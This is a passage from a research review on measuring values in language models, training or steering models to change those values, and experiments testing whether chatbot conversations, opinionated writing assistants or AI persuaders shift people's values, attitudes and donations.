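Lee, Bardi and colleagues (2022), in *Are value–behavior relations stronger than previously thought?*, describe the links past research found between values and behaviour as usually weak to moderate. By a common convention, a correlation of 0.1 is weak and one of 0.3 is moderate. The correlation of −0.18 between tradition and drinking in South Africa is typical, falling between the two in strength. Even at 0.3, a value score accounts for only 9% of the variance in how often people do something.

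Some values predict behaviour better than others. In *Values and Behavior*, Bardi and Schwartz (2003) compared each of the ten values with behaviours that express it. The links were strong for stimulation and tradition, moderate for hedonism, power, universalism and self-direction, and only marginal for security, conformity, achievement and benevolence. One likely reason is that social pressure leads most people to keep promises to their friends whatever they value, while there is no such pressure to take up parachuting. If so, benevolence scores should be especially poor at predicting how chatbots differ in behaviour, since developers train nearly all of them to be helpful.

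In a large and varied sample, Lee and colleagues found that values predicted behaviour better among people who rated them highly than among people who rated them low. This was true even of spending on clothes and shoes, which depends heavily on circumstances. *How Far Into the Future Can Values Predict Behavior?* (2024) reports a similar pattern for later behaviour, including donations to charity. A single correlation for a whole sample can therefore understate how well a value predicts behaviour among the people who care about it most.

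Much of this evidence consists of people's own reports of what they do. To reduce memory errors, Skimina, Cieciuch and colleagues (2019), in *Behavioral Signatures of Values in Everyday Behavior in Retrospective and Real-Time Self-Reports*, contacted 374 people seven times a day for a week. They asked what the people had been doing in the past 15 minutes and how important nine values had been during it. But both answers still came from the same person. Some behaviours in this research also come close to restating the value they are matched with, as celebrating religious holidays does for tradition. Correlations with behaviour that other people observe could well be lower.

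Values may also influence choices indirectly, by making some actions seem more attractive. *Social Construction of the Value–Behavior Relation* describes an experiment in which people chose between two actions in imagined situations. Their values predicted their choices, but not after the researchers controlled for how attractive each action seemed. This result is consistent with an indirect influence, and it means that a researcher needs to know how a person sees the options. According to *Values and Behavior Among Minorities in Southwest China*, for example, Turkish people attach as much importance to equality as people elsewhere do, but less to equality between men and women.

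### Do a model's ratings match its choices?

Whether an unprompted model's scores match its behaviour is a separate question from whether its behaviour changes when a researcher changes the scores through training or a prompt. Rozen's models answered consistently in prompted roles, but this does not show whether an unprompted model's scores match its behaviour.

In *STONIC*, a typical model's later choices agreed with its ratings 73% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Tied ratings counted as half a point, so at most 27% of the choices contradicted the ratings. Agreement was about 62% for the everyday queries from *Value Portrait* and 72% to 74% for three collections of dilemmas. The ten configurations that met all the study's criteria had all been fine-tuned to follow instructions.

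That is reasonable consistency, but the ratings and choices concerned the same responses. It is easier to predict what a diner will order from her ratings of every dish on the menu than from how much she says she values health. A value score has to predict choices between things the respondent has never rated. Questionnaire scores did this poorly for the models' free answers in the same study, and also in Ye and colleagues' comparison of models' safety.

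Running the same kind of test on models as on people would require one value score and one measure of behaviour from each of many models. Detecting a correlation of 0.3 with 80% probability takes about 85 independent respondents. Ye and colleagues had 17 models, and with that many, a correlation must reach about 0.48 to be statistically significant. Models from the same family resemble one another, so the correlation would have to be higher still. A small study that finds no significant correlation therefore can't show that models' scores predict behaviour less well than people's do.

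### Training a model on survey ratings

Rokeach changed how students ranked equality and then checked whether they joined a civil rights organisation. Nie, Mai and colleagues (2025), in *From Value Conditioning to Behavioral Shift*, did something similar with Falcon3 7B, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B. They

1. wrote 594 short descriptions of Schwartz's ten values in everyday life,
2. had each model rate every description from 1 to 6 under several wordings, and took the most common rating as its baseline,
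3. changed all the ratings for one target value to 1 and left the others at the baseline,
4. fine-tuned a separate copy of the model on these ratings for each value.

They also trained a control copy on the unchanged baseline ratings, so that any difference from it would come from the altered ratings.

On descriptions not used in training, ratings of the target value fell by an average of 2.26 points in Falcon, 2.39 in Llama and 2.57 in Qwen, while ratings of the other values moved by only 0.18 to 0.56 points. The models had evidently learned which statements belong together rather than only memorising sentences.

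The harder test used posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong. GPT-4o labelled the main value in each post and the verdicts to expect from people who hold that value strongly or weakly. In one post, a woman has refused to lend a friend a large sum because she has only just got out of debt. GPT-4o labelled the value as security, which means that someone who cares about security should side with the woman and someone who doesn't should blame her. Two people checked 290 of the labels and found them generally reasonable.

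Nie and colleagues measured how far the training moved the probabilities of the three possible verdicts:

gain = change in the weak-commitment verdict − change in the strong-commitment verdict + ½ × change in the remaining verdict

Suppose the control copy sides with the woman with a probability of 60% and blames her with 30%, and the trained copy gives 50% and 40%. The gain is 10 + 10 = 20%. A complete reversal from one verdict to the other would score 200%. These are the gains for the values with enough posts:

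| Target value | Posts | Falcon3 7B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-direction | 500 | 12.5% | 25.6% | 8.7% |
| Achievement | 95 | 13.7% | 19.2% | 39.6% |
| Power | 243 | −0.9% | 7.4% | 5.4% |
| Security | 500 | 10.6% | 12.4% | 60.7% |
| Conformity | 500 | −3.6% | −2.4% | −3.0% |
| Benevolence | 500 | 3.5% | 9.0% | 14.0% |
| Universalism | 500 | 3.6% | 8.2% | 14.6% |
| Weighted average | 2,838 | 5.1% | 10.6% | 18.5% |

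Most shifts are in the expected direction, but they are much smaller than the changes in the ratings. Qwen's average of 18.5% is equivalent to moving about nine percentage points from one verdict to its opposite. Security accounts for more than half of that average, which would be 9.5% without it. Training in the opposite direction, with the target ratings set to 6, had weaker effects, perhaps because most baseline ratings were already high.

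Conformity showed no gain in any of the three models, although its ratings had fallen. Nie and colleagues suspected that the wording was the cause. About 75% of the conformity descriptions contained words of restraint such as "obey" and "rules", and only 20% contained words of action such as "choose" and "support". After GPT-4o rewrote them in more active language, all three models showed gains of between 2.0% and 3.6%. Rewriting the universalism descriptions in the language of restraint reduced Qwen's gain from 14.6% to −11.8%.

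This is good evidence that the wording matters, but it weakens the claim that the training changed a value. If the training had lowered the importance of universalism in general, a paraphrase should not have reversed the effect. Part of the shift may be unrelated to values. A model trained to give many low ratings might blame people more readily, which would look like success on posts where weak commitment to a value favours blame. The conformity result is evidence against this being the full explanation, because rewriting the descriptions changed the outcome while the target ratings stayed at 1. Researchers could check by analysing the posts where weak commitment favours blame separately from those where it favours acquittal.

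Nie and colleagues also had the models play MACHIAVELLI, a set of text-based games that records how many points a player earns and how much harm it does. Lowering achievement reduced the game score in all three models, by 3.1 to 9.6 points. Players are instructed to pursue achievements in the games, so the training closely matched the test. Lowering power left the measure of power-seeking unchanged in Qwen, reduced it by 1.7 in Falcon and raised it by 5.5 in Llama. Nie and colleagues point out that their descriptions of power mostly concern legitimate influence, wealth and reputation, whereas the games count harmful ways of gaining power.

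The experiment shows that training a model on ratings can affect its other answers. No prompt told the trained models to play a role during these tests, so they were not simply following a description. The experiment does not show that an untrained model's ratings predict its behaviour, and the power result is a reason not to treat a lower score as proof of safer conduct.

### Playing a person with one dominant value

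Yehudai, Rozen and Gera (2026), in *Teaching Values to Machines*, changed the prompt instead of the model. They told seven models to imagine being "a person who greatly values power", or one of Schwartz's nine other values, and added a short definition. Each model then completed the 40-item PVQ and five other questionnaires, 100 times per prompt.

One measure of behaviour was a charity game. A player can keep 15 Israeli shekels or give them to a partner, in which case a charity receives another 15. Another measure was a questionnaire that asked how often the respondent had done each of 85 everyday things in the past year. The models had no money to give away and no past year to report on, so all of these measures recorded only answers to further questions.

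To imitate a population, Yehudai and colleagues mixed the answers in proportion to the number of people who put each value first. About 53% of people have no single dominant value, and the models' answers without a value prompt stood in for them. The researchers then correlated the ten value scores with the behaviour scores, and compared this table of correlations with the one from human studies. The match, itself a correlation, averaged

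- 0.78 for the charity game,
- 0.73 for everyday behaviour,
- 0.64 for the Big Five personality traits,
- 0.45 for the causes people donate to,
- 0.39 for a scale of helping and sharing.

These figures measure how closely the pattern of correlations between values and behaviour in a model matches the pattern in people, not how strongly values predict behaviour. Suppose three values correlate with giving at 0.20, 0.05 and −0.15 in people, and at 0.80, 0.20 and −0.60 in a model. The match is a perfect 1, although the correlations are four times as strong in the model, so this method cannot show whether a model exaggerates the human pattern.

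The human result for the charity game is also uncertain, because it comes from 46 business students. In a sample of that size, a true correlation of 0.30 could easily appear as 0.15 or 0.45. Results also varied between models. On the helping scale, the match ranged from −0.04 for Llama 3 8B to 0.60 for the large Qwen3 model.

The prompts contain much of the answer. The definition of benevolence mentions being helpful, honest and loyal, and the definition of tradition mentions being devout. When the prompt gave only the name of the value, the models' answers followed the expected oppositions less consistently. Like Rozen's earlier study of the value circle, the experiment shows that models can answer as people with a described value tend to. It doesn't show how any of the models behave without the description.

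Yehudai and colleagues also tried a variation that comes closer to testing prediction from scores. They replaced the description with a PVQ that a value-prompted model had already filled in. The average match over all the behaviour questionnaires was 0.42, compared with 0.59 for the description. GPT-OSS-120B's match rose slightly, from 0.66 to 0.68, while the large Qwen3 model's fell from 0.56 to 0.17. Some models can therefore work out from a set of answers how such a respondent would answer other questions. This is useful for simulating surveys, but the scores still describe the character rather than the model playing it.

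### Advice fitted to a user's 19 values

In *Personalized Alignment of Language Models with Human Value Profiles*, Poole and Jahanbakhsh (2026) started with 959 Americans who had completed the 57-item PVQ and selected 152 with very different priorities. They then tested whether a model could give each person advice that reflected their 19 values, using 1,501 invented situations in which values conflict.

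Few of the 19 values matter in any one situation, so the method first selects the relevant ones. Another language model gives each value a relevance of 0, 0.5 or 1, and a program multiplies this by the user's centred score. Suppose a question about moving abroad for a job has these results:

| Value | User's score | Relevance | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caring for close others | +0.5 | 1 | +0.5 |
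| Personal security | +0.8 | 0.5 | +0.4 |
| Achievement | −0.6 | 1 | −0.6 |

In the prompt, the researchers told the model to emphasise caring and security, the two highest-scoring values, and to give less weight to achievement. They also tried fine-tuning the model on pairs of answers in which one answer expressed a given value and the other did not.

GPT-4o-mini rated how strongly each answer expressed the relevant values. Poole and Jahanbakhsh then computed the rank correlation between those ratings and the user's profile. For Llama 3.1 8B, the averages were

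| What the model received | Rank correlation | Logical quality (1–5) |
|---|---|---|
| The question alone | 0.131 | 4.00 |
| The user's age, gender, politics and ethnicity | 0.133 | 3.95 |
| All 19 values | 0.292 | 3.64 |
| The selected values | 0.372 | 3.81 |
| The selected values, plus fine-tuning | 0.522 | 3.41 |

Demographic details added almost nothing. Selecting a few values worked better than supplying all 19, which suggests that the model was poor at identifying which ones applied. Every method worked worst for users who put power or achievement first. Poole and Jahanbakhsh suspect that the model's cautious and prosocial tendencies make it less able to serve these users.

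Human raters noticed a much smaller change. Fifty-one participants rated how strongly some of the answers expressed particular values, on a scale from 1 to 6. The selected values averaged 4.62 in answers with the targeted prompt and 4.44 in ordinary ones, and the study reports the difference as 0.19. Ratings of other values hardly changed, so the prompt had the intended effect, but a reader might not notice it in a single answer. The participants did not rate the values in the fine-tuned model's answers, so the figure of 0.522 comes from the automatic rater alone.

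Poole and Jahanbakhsh say they are not trying to predict what users will choose. Their results show how well a model can follow someone else's profile when it writes. The experiment does not use the model's own unprompted scores.

### Intrinsic and prompted values

The prompts in these experiments might strengthen something already present in a model or work in some other way. Han, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *Dual Mechanisms of Value Expression*, looked inside the models to find out which. They call values that a model expresses without instruction "intrinsic" and values that it expresses because a prompt asks for them "prompted". In the terms used here, both are expressed values.

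As a model processes text, each layer adds to a long list of numbers that carries information to later layers. In Qwen2.5-7B, the main model in the study, the list has 3,584 numbers. Han and colleagues collected 26,334 real user queries and had the model answer them with and without an instruction to prioritise a value. GPT-4o-mini sorted the answers by whether they expressed the value. The researchers then averaged the lists within each group and subtracted:

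direction for a value = average when expressed − average when not expressed

They did this separately for the instructed and the uninstructed answers, which gave each of the ten values a prompted direction and an intrinsic direction. They steered the model by adding a multiple of one direction to its list of numbers while it answered.

Averaged over ten values and five languages, steering raised the matching PVQ score by 1.74 points with the intrinsic direction and 2.21 with the prompted one. The researchers chose which layer to steer partly by its effect on the PVQ, so these gains somewhat overstate the effect. But steering also made the model favour the target value in separate dilemmas.

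The two directions for a value overlap. Han and colleagues extracted the shared part for each of the ten values and mapped these parts together. The map resembled Schwartz's circle, especially in its four higher-order groups. The same analysis of the differences between the directions produced no circle, so the shared part seems to contain most of the information about how values are related.

To find out what each direction adds, the researchers removed the part it shared with the other. For example, if each direction had two numbers instead of 3,584, and the intrinsic one were (3, 1) and the prompted one (4, 0), removing the shared part from the intrinsic direction would leave (0, 1). After this step, what remained of the intrinsic direction raised PVQ scores by only 0.47 points, while what remained of the prompted direction still raised them by 1.62.

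The intrinsic remainder also produced more varied text than the prompted remainder. With the intrinsic remainder, 40% of the two-word sequences in the model's answers were distinct, compared with 20% with the prompted remainder, where the model kept repeating stock words such as "goal" and "excellence". The component that prompting adds was also similar for all ten values. When Han and colleagues steered with this common component alone, the model followed instructions more readily in general, including instructions about grammatical gender in translations.

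Value prompts make the model more compliant, whichever value they name. High scores in the experiments that used such prompts therefore partly measure obedience, and are not evidence of the model's usual priorities.

The intrinsic directions are better evidence about the model's ordinary behaviour, but they can reflect a query's topic as well as the value, because the answers that express security and those that don't can come from different queries. If most of the answers that express security are replies to questions about burglar alarms, the direction will partly represent the subject of burglary. Comparing several answers to the same query would separate the value from the topic.

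Han and colleagues also tested steering in the MACHIAVELLI games. Adding the direction for power increased power-seeking and harmful acts, and adding the one for benevolence reduced both. The power direction had been built to raise PVQ scores for power, so the scores and the conduct changed together, unlike in Nie's experiment. This shows that one change inside a model can affect both. Only a comparison of many models can show whether unmodified models with different power scores also play the games differently.

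## Whether talking to a model changes a person's values

A model's expressed values matter more if its users come to share them. To find out whether they do, researchers use the same design as Rokeach's laboratory experiments, with a chatbot conversation in place of his message. They measure people's values before the conversation (the pre-test) and after it (the post-test), and a control group skips the conversation. The effect of the conversation is

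(after − before, with the chatbot) − (after − before, without it).

If ratings of achievement rise by 0.5 points among people who talk to a chatbot and by 0.2 in the control group, the effect is 0.3 points.

### Advice on other people's dilemmas

*Deflecting the Value Compass* (Rahman, Sadek and Desai, 2026) applied this design to values with 200 American adults. The study used three dilemmas adapted from Reddit posts. Each sets someone's own interests against obligations to others. In one, a 23-year-old pays half the household rent and looks after a sibling with a learning disability, but has signed a lease on a home two hours away.

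The session lasted about half an hour and had three phases. In each phase, participants

1. read a new dilemma,
2. wrote at least 30 words of advice,
3. rated 19 of the 57 portraits in the PVQ-RR, one for each of Schwartz's 19 values.

AI was used only in the second phase, before participants wrote their advice. Three groups of 50 talked to GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 or Gemini 3 Flash for up to ten minutes. The researchers instructed the models to act as a "thinking partner" that helps people reason without advocating values or recommending a decision. In the same interface, the control group read a fixed text of about 350 words that combined the three models' restatements of the considerations already in the dilemma.

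Rahman and colleagues split the questionnaire into three forms, so participants never rated the same portrait twice and could not simply repeat remembered answers. But each form had only one item per value, which is too few to measure a value, so they scored only the four higher-order groups. In a preliminary study of 100 people, scores from different forms correlated at 0.79 on average, which is good for such short scales.

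### How far personal focus moved

Personal focus is the half of the value circle that contains openness to change and self-enhancement, the values that concern a person's own interests. The other half, social focus, contains conservation and self-transcendence, which concern relations with others. The study's main score is the difference between the two halves:

(4*O* + 3*E*)/7 − (5*C* + 5*T*)/10

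Here *O*, *E*, *C* and *T* are a person's average ratings for openness, self-enhancement, conservation and self-transcendence, and the weights are the numbers of items. Centring does not affect this score, because it subtracts the same amount from both halves.

All four groups began slightly on the social side, with averages between −0.29 and −0.47. After the conversations, personal focus had risen in all three chatbot groups relative to the control group:

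| Model | Shift in points | Effect size (*d*) | Median words in first reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | +0.43 | 0.51 | 151 |
| Claude | +0.38 | 0.46 | 191 |
| Gemini | +0.31 | 0.37 | 87 |

Each shift was statistically significant, but the differences between the models were not. Someone who rated all three self-enhancement items one point higher and changed nothing else would shift by 3/7, or 0.43. Most of the shift came from self-enhancement, which covers achievement and power. Participants did not report caring much less about other people, as their uncentred ratings of self-transcendence fell by at most 0.20 points. The centred ratings fell further, partly because participants gave higher ratings overall.

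These effects are about as large as those in the 25 experiments that Russo and colleagues reviewed, although the researchers' prompt named no values. However, the conversation may not be the only cause. The chatbot groups spent about four minutes longer on the second phase, so they had more time to think. The models could also raise new considerations, while the control text only restated old ones. The study did not score which option participants recommended, so it cannot show whether the shift affected their advice.

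### Active values and lasting priorities

By the third phase, the differences between the chatbot groups and the control group ranged from −0.06 to +0.08 points, and none was significant. Rahman and colleagues conclude that the conversations temporarily changed which values were active, but not participants' lasting priorities. This agrees with Bardi and Goodwin's view that a single conversation usually brings a value to mind only for a while.

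The return was less complete than it appears from these figures. Between the second and third phases, personal focus fell by 0.20 to 0.27 points in the chatbot groups and rose by 0.11 in the control group, so the control group's rise accounts for about a third of the narrowing between them. With just 50 people per group, the study could reliably detect only differences of about 0.37 points or more, so it could have missed a remaining effect of 0.1 or 0.2 points.

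The design can detect a temporary change in which values are active, but not a lasting change in priorities, because participants completed the last questionnaire in the same session. A test of lasting change would have to measure values again weeks or months later, without a dilemma just beforehand. It would also need to cover repeated use, since cultivation theory attributes television's influence to years of viewing. Such an experiment is more practical with chatbots than it was with television, because a developer could randomly assign consenting users to different versions of a model for months.

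Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, tested people again two weeks after they talked to a chatbot. First, 53 people in Hong Kong rated on a 9-point scale how immoral certain acts were, such as a manager promoting a relative who performs poorly. The chatbot then tried to lower ratings above 5 and raise ratings below 5. Among the 47 people who returned, the average rating for acts they had judged harshly fell from 7.48 to 6.98 after the conversation, and was 6.81 two weeks later.

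Despite the paper's title, these ratings measure attitudes to particular acts rather than values. Someone can judge favouritism less harshly without caring less about fairness. The design is also open to regression to the mean, in which a rating that is unusually high by chance tends to be lower next time, whatever happens in between. People may remember and repeat their first ratings on the same day but not two weeks later, so regression could make an effect seem to grow. The control scenarios are a poor check on this because they mixed high and low first ratings, so the drifts towards the middle would largely cancel out. Teng and colleagues report that further analyses ruled out regression, but choosing the direction of persuasion at random would have avoided the problem.

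### Writing with an opinionated assistant

Assistants that suggest text can influence people who only want help with writing. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues, 2023), 1,506 Americans wrote a short post on whether social media is good for society. A third wrote alone. The others received suggestions from GPT-3, which the researchers had prompted to argue for or against social media.

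In a survey afterwards, 45% of people who had written with the favourable assistant said that social media was good for society, compared with 35% of those who had written alone. The effects were small in both directions (*d* = 0.22 and 0.19). The researchers left out a pre-test because people who have stated an opinion may feel committed to it. Random assignment makes the groups comparable without one, but the survey cannot show which individuals changed their minds.

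Later experiments found a similar effect on more divisive subjects, including the death penalty and voting rights for people convicted of felonies. According to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*, more than 2,500 people took part, and the views of those given a biased assistant shifted almost half a point on a five-point scale towards the assistant's position. Views shifted even among people who accepted none of the suggestions, and a disclaimer that AI can make mistakes did little to prevent the shift. These experiments, like the first, measured attitudes rather than values.

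### Debaters, canvassers and real donations

In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared chatbots with skilled human persuaders in four experiments with 6,923 people. In three of the experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100 before and after a text conversation. The human persuaders included 56 elite competitive debaters, who chose the issues, prepared for about eight hours and could win cash prizes. The debaters moved opinion 8.3 points more than a chat about a neutral topic did, and AI moved it 4.6 points more than the debaters did.

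The AI's advantage seems to come from the amount of information it provides. When the researchers limited the AI to the debaters' typing speed and message length, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37, and it did no better than debaters who had received extra coaching. Inaccurate claims were about as persuasive as accurate ones. This kind of persuasion probably works by changing beliefs about what a policy does, which in Hollen's account can change attitudes without changing values.

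In the fourth experiment, participants received a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to Save the Children after talking to Claude Opus 4.6 or to a professional canvasser. Compared with a neutral conversation, Claude raised the average donation by 21 pence and the canvassers by 7 pence. A donation is better evidence of influence than a rating because it cost participants money, though at most £1. It is still not evidence that their values changed. The researchers had told Claude to explain what individual donations achieve, so participants may have given more because they thought their money would do more good.

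Most of the influence faded. In a follow-up a median of ten months later, AI's effect on attitudes had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and human persuaders no longer had a detectable effect. About four and a half months after the donation experiment, neither Claude nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation.

### Measuring a conversation instead of a broadcast

Everyone who watched the Great American Values Test saw the same programme, but a chatbot writes a different message for each user. These messages may still be quite similar. Rahman and colleagues measured how similar texts were in meaning, on a scale with a maximum of 1. The same model's replies to different people about one dilemma had an average similarity of 0.88 to 0.90, compared with 0.49 to 0.56 for the participants' own messages. Even so, participants' advice shared more words with the replies they had received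 from their model than with the same model's replies to someone else about the same dilemma. A researcher therefore needs each user's transcript to know what that user was exposed to.

Users also steer the conversation. An ambitious woman may ask a chatbot about salaries, get an answer about them and then rate achievement highly. Her transcript and her ratings would match even if the chatbot had no influence on her. Similarly, in the writing experiment, people who already agreed with the assistant accepted more of its suggestions. Random assignment protects comparisons between groups, but comparing heavy and light users within a group brings back the self-selection that makes television research hard to interpret.

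The clearest advantage of studying chatbots is that software can record the exposure exactly. The television researchers had to rely on viewers to report interruptions, whereas Jakesch and colleagues logged every keystroke and every suggestion participants accepted. But a log of what appeared on the screen doesn't show what the user read or thought about. In the value study, the number of words a participant received did not predict the size of the shift.

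### Do users take on the model's values?

Rahman and colleagues link the shift to earlier findings that models favour the values of Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic societies, where people tend to give more weight to personal interests. Their experiment did not test this explanation, and the questionnaire evidence on models counts against it. If users had adopted the priorities in the *STONIC* profiles, where power came last, self-enhancement should have fallen. Models do score high on self-direction, which is part of personal focus, but self-direction was not the main source of the shift.

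Those profiles come from other models, and a model can emphasise different values in conversation than in a questionnaire. Researchers would need to label the values in the transcripts to find out what the participants read. Even then, the agreement between the three models would not show that their values caused the shift, because all three groups also had the same prompt, the same kind of conversation and the extra time.

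The effect of a message also depends on what users think of its source. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* reports an experiment in which ChatGPT tried to persuade people to accept the consensus among economists. ChatGPT was less persuasive when people perceived it as politically biased, so we can't predict how users will change from a model's text alone.

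To isolate the influence of a model's values, researchers would have to vary those values and keep everything else the same. They could randomly assign people to one of three versions of a model, which emphasise personal interests, obligations to others, or both equally. The dilemmas, number of messages and length of replies would be the same for every version. Labellers who did not know which version had written a reply could check that the versions differed as intended. If users moved towards the values their version emphasised, the model's values would be the cause. If every group moved towards personal focus, the cause would more likely be something the conversations had in common.

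The experiment with opposed writing assistants makes this comparison for attitudes. *Stereotypical bias amplification and reversal in an experimental model of human interaction* adds a baseline measurement. Its participants received descriptions from GPT-3.5 that reinforced stereotypes, challenged them or were neutral. Their stereotyped judgements grew stronger when the descriptions reinforced stereotypes and reversed when the descriptions challenged them.

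A version of this experiment for values should include models that differ only as much as real products do, because an effect found with extreme models would show that models can change values, but not that ordinary use does. Smaller differences between models would probably have smaller effects. Reliably detecting a difference of 0.2 points instead of 0.37 would take about 170 people per model rather than 50, plus extra at the start to allow for people who do not return for a later test.
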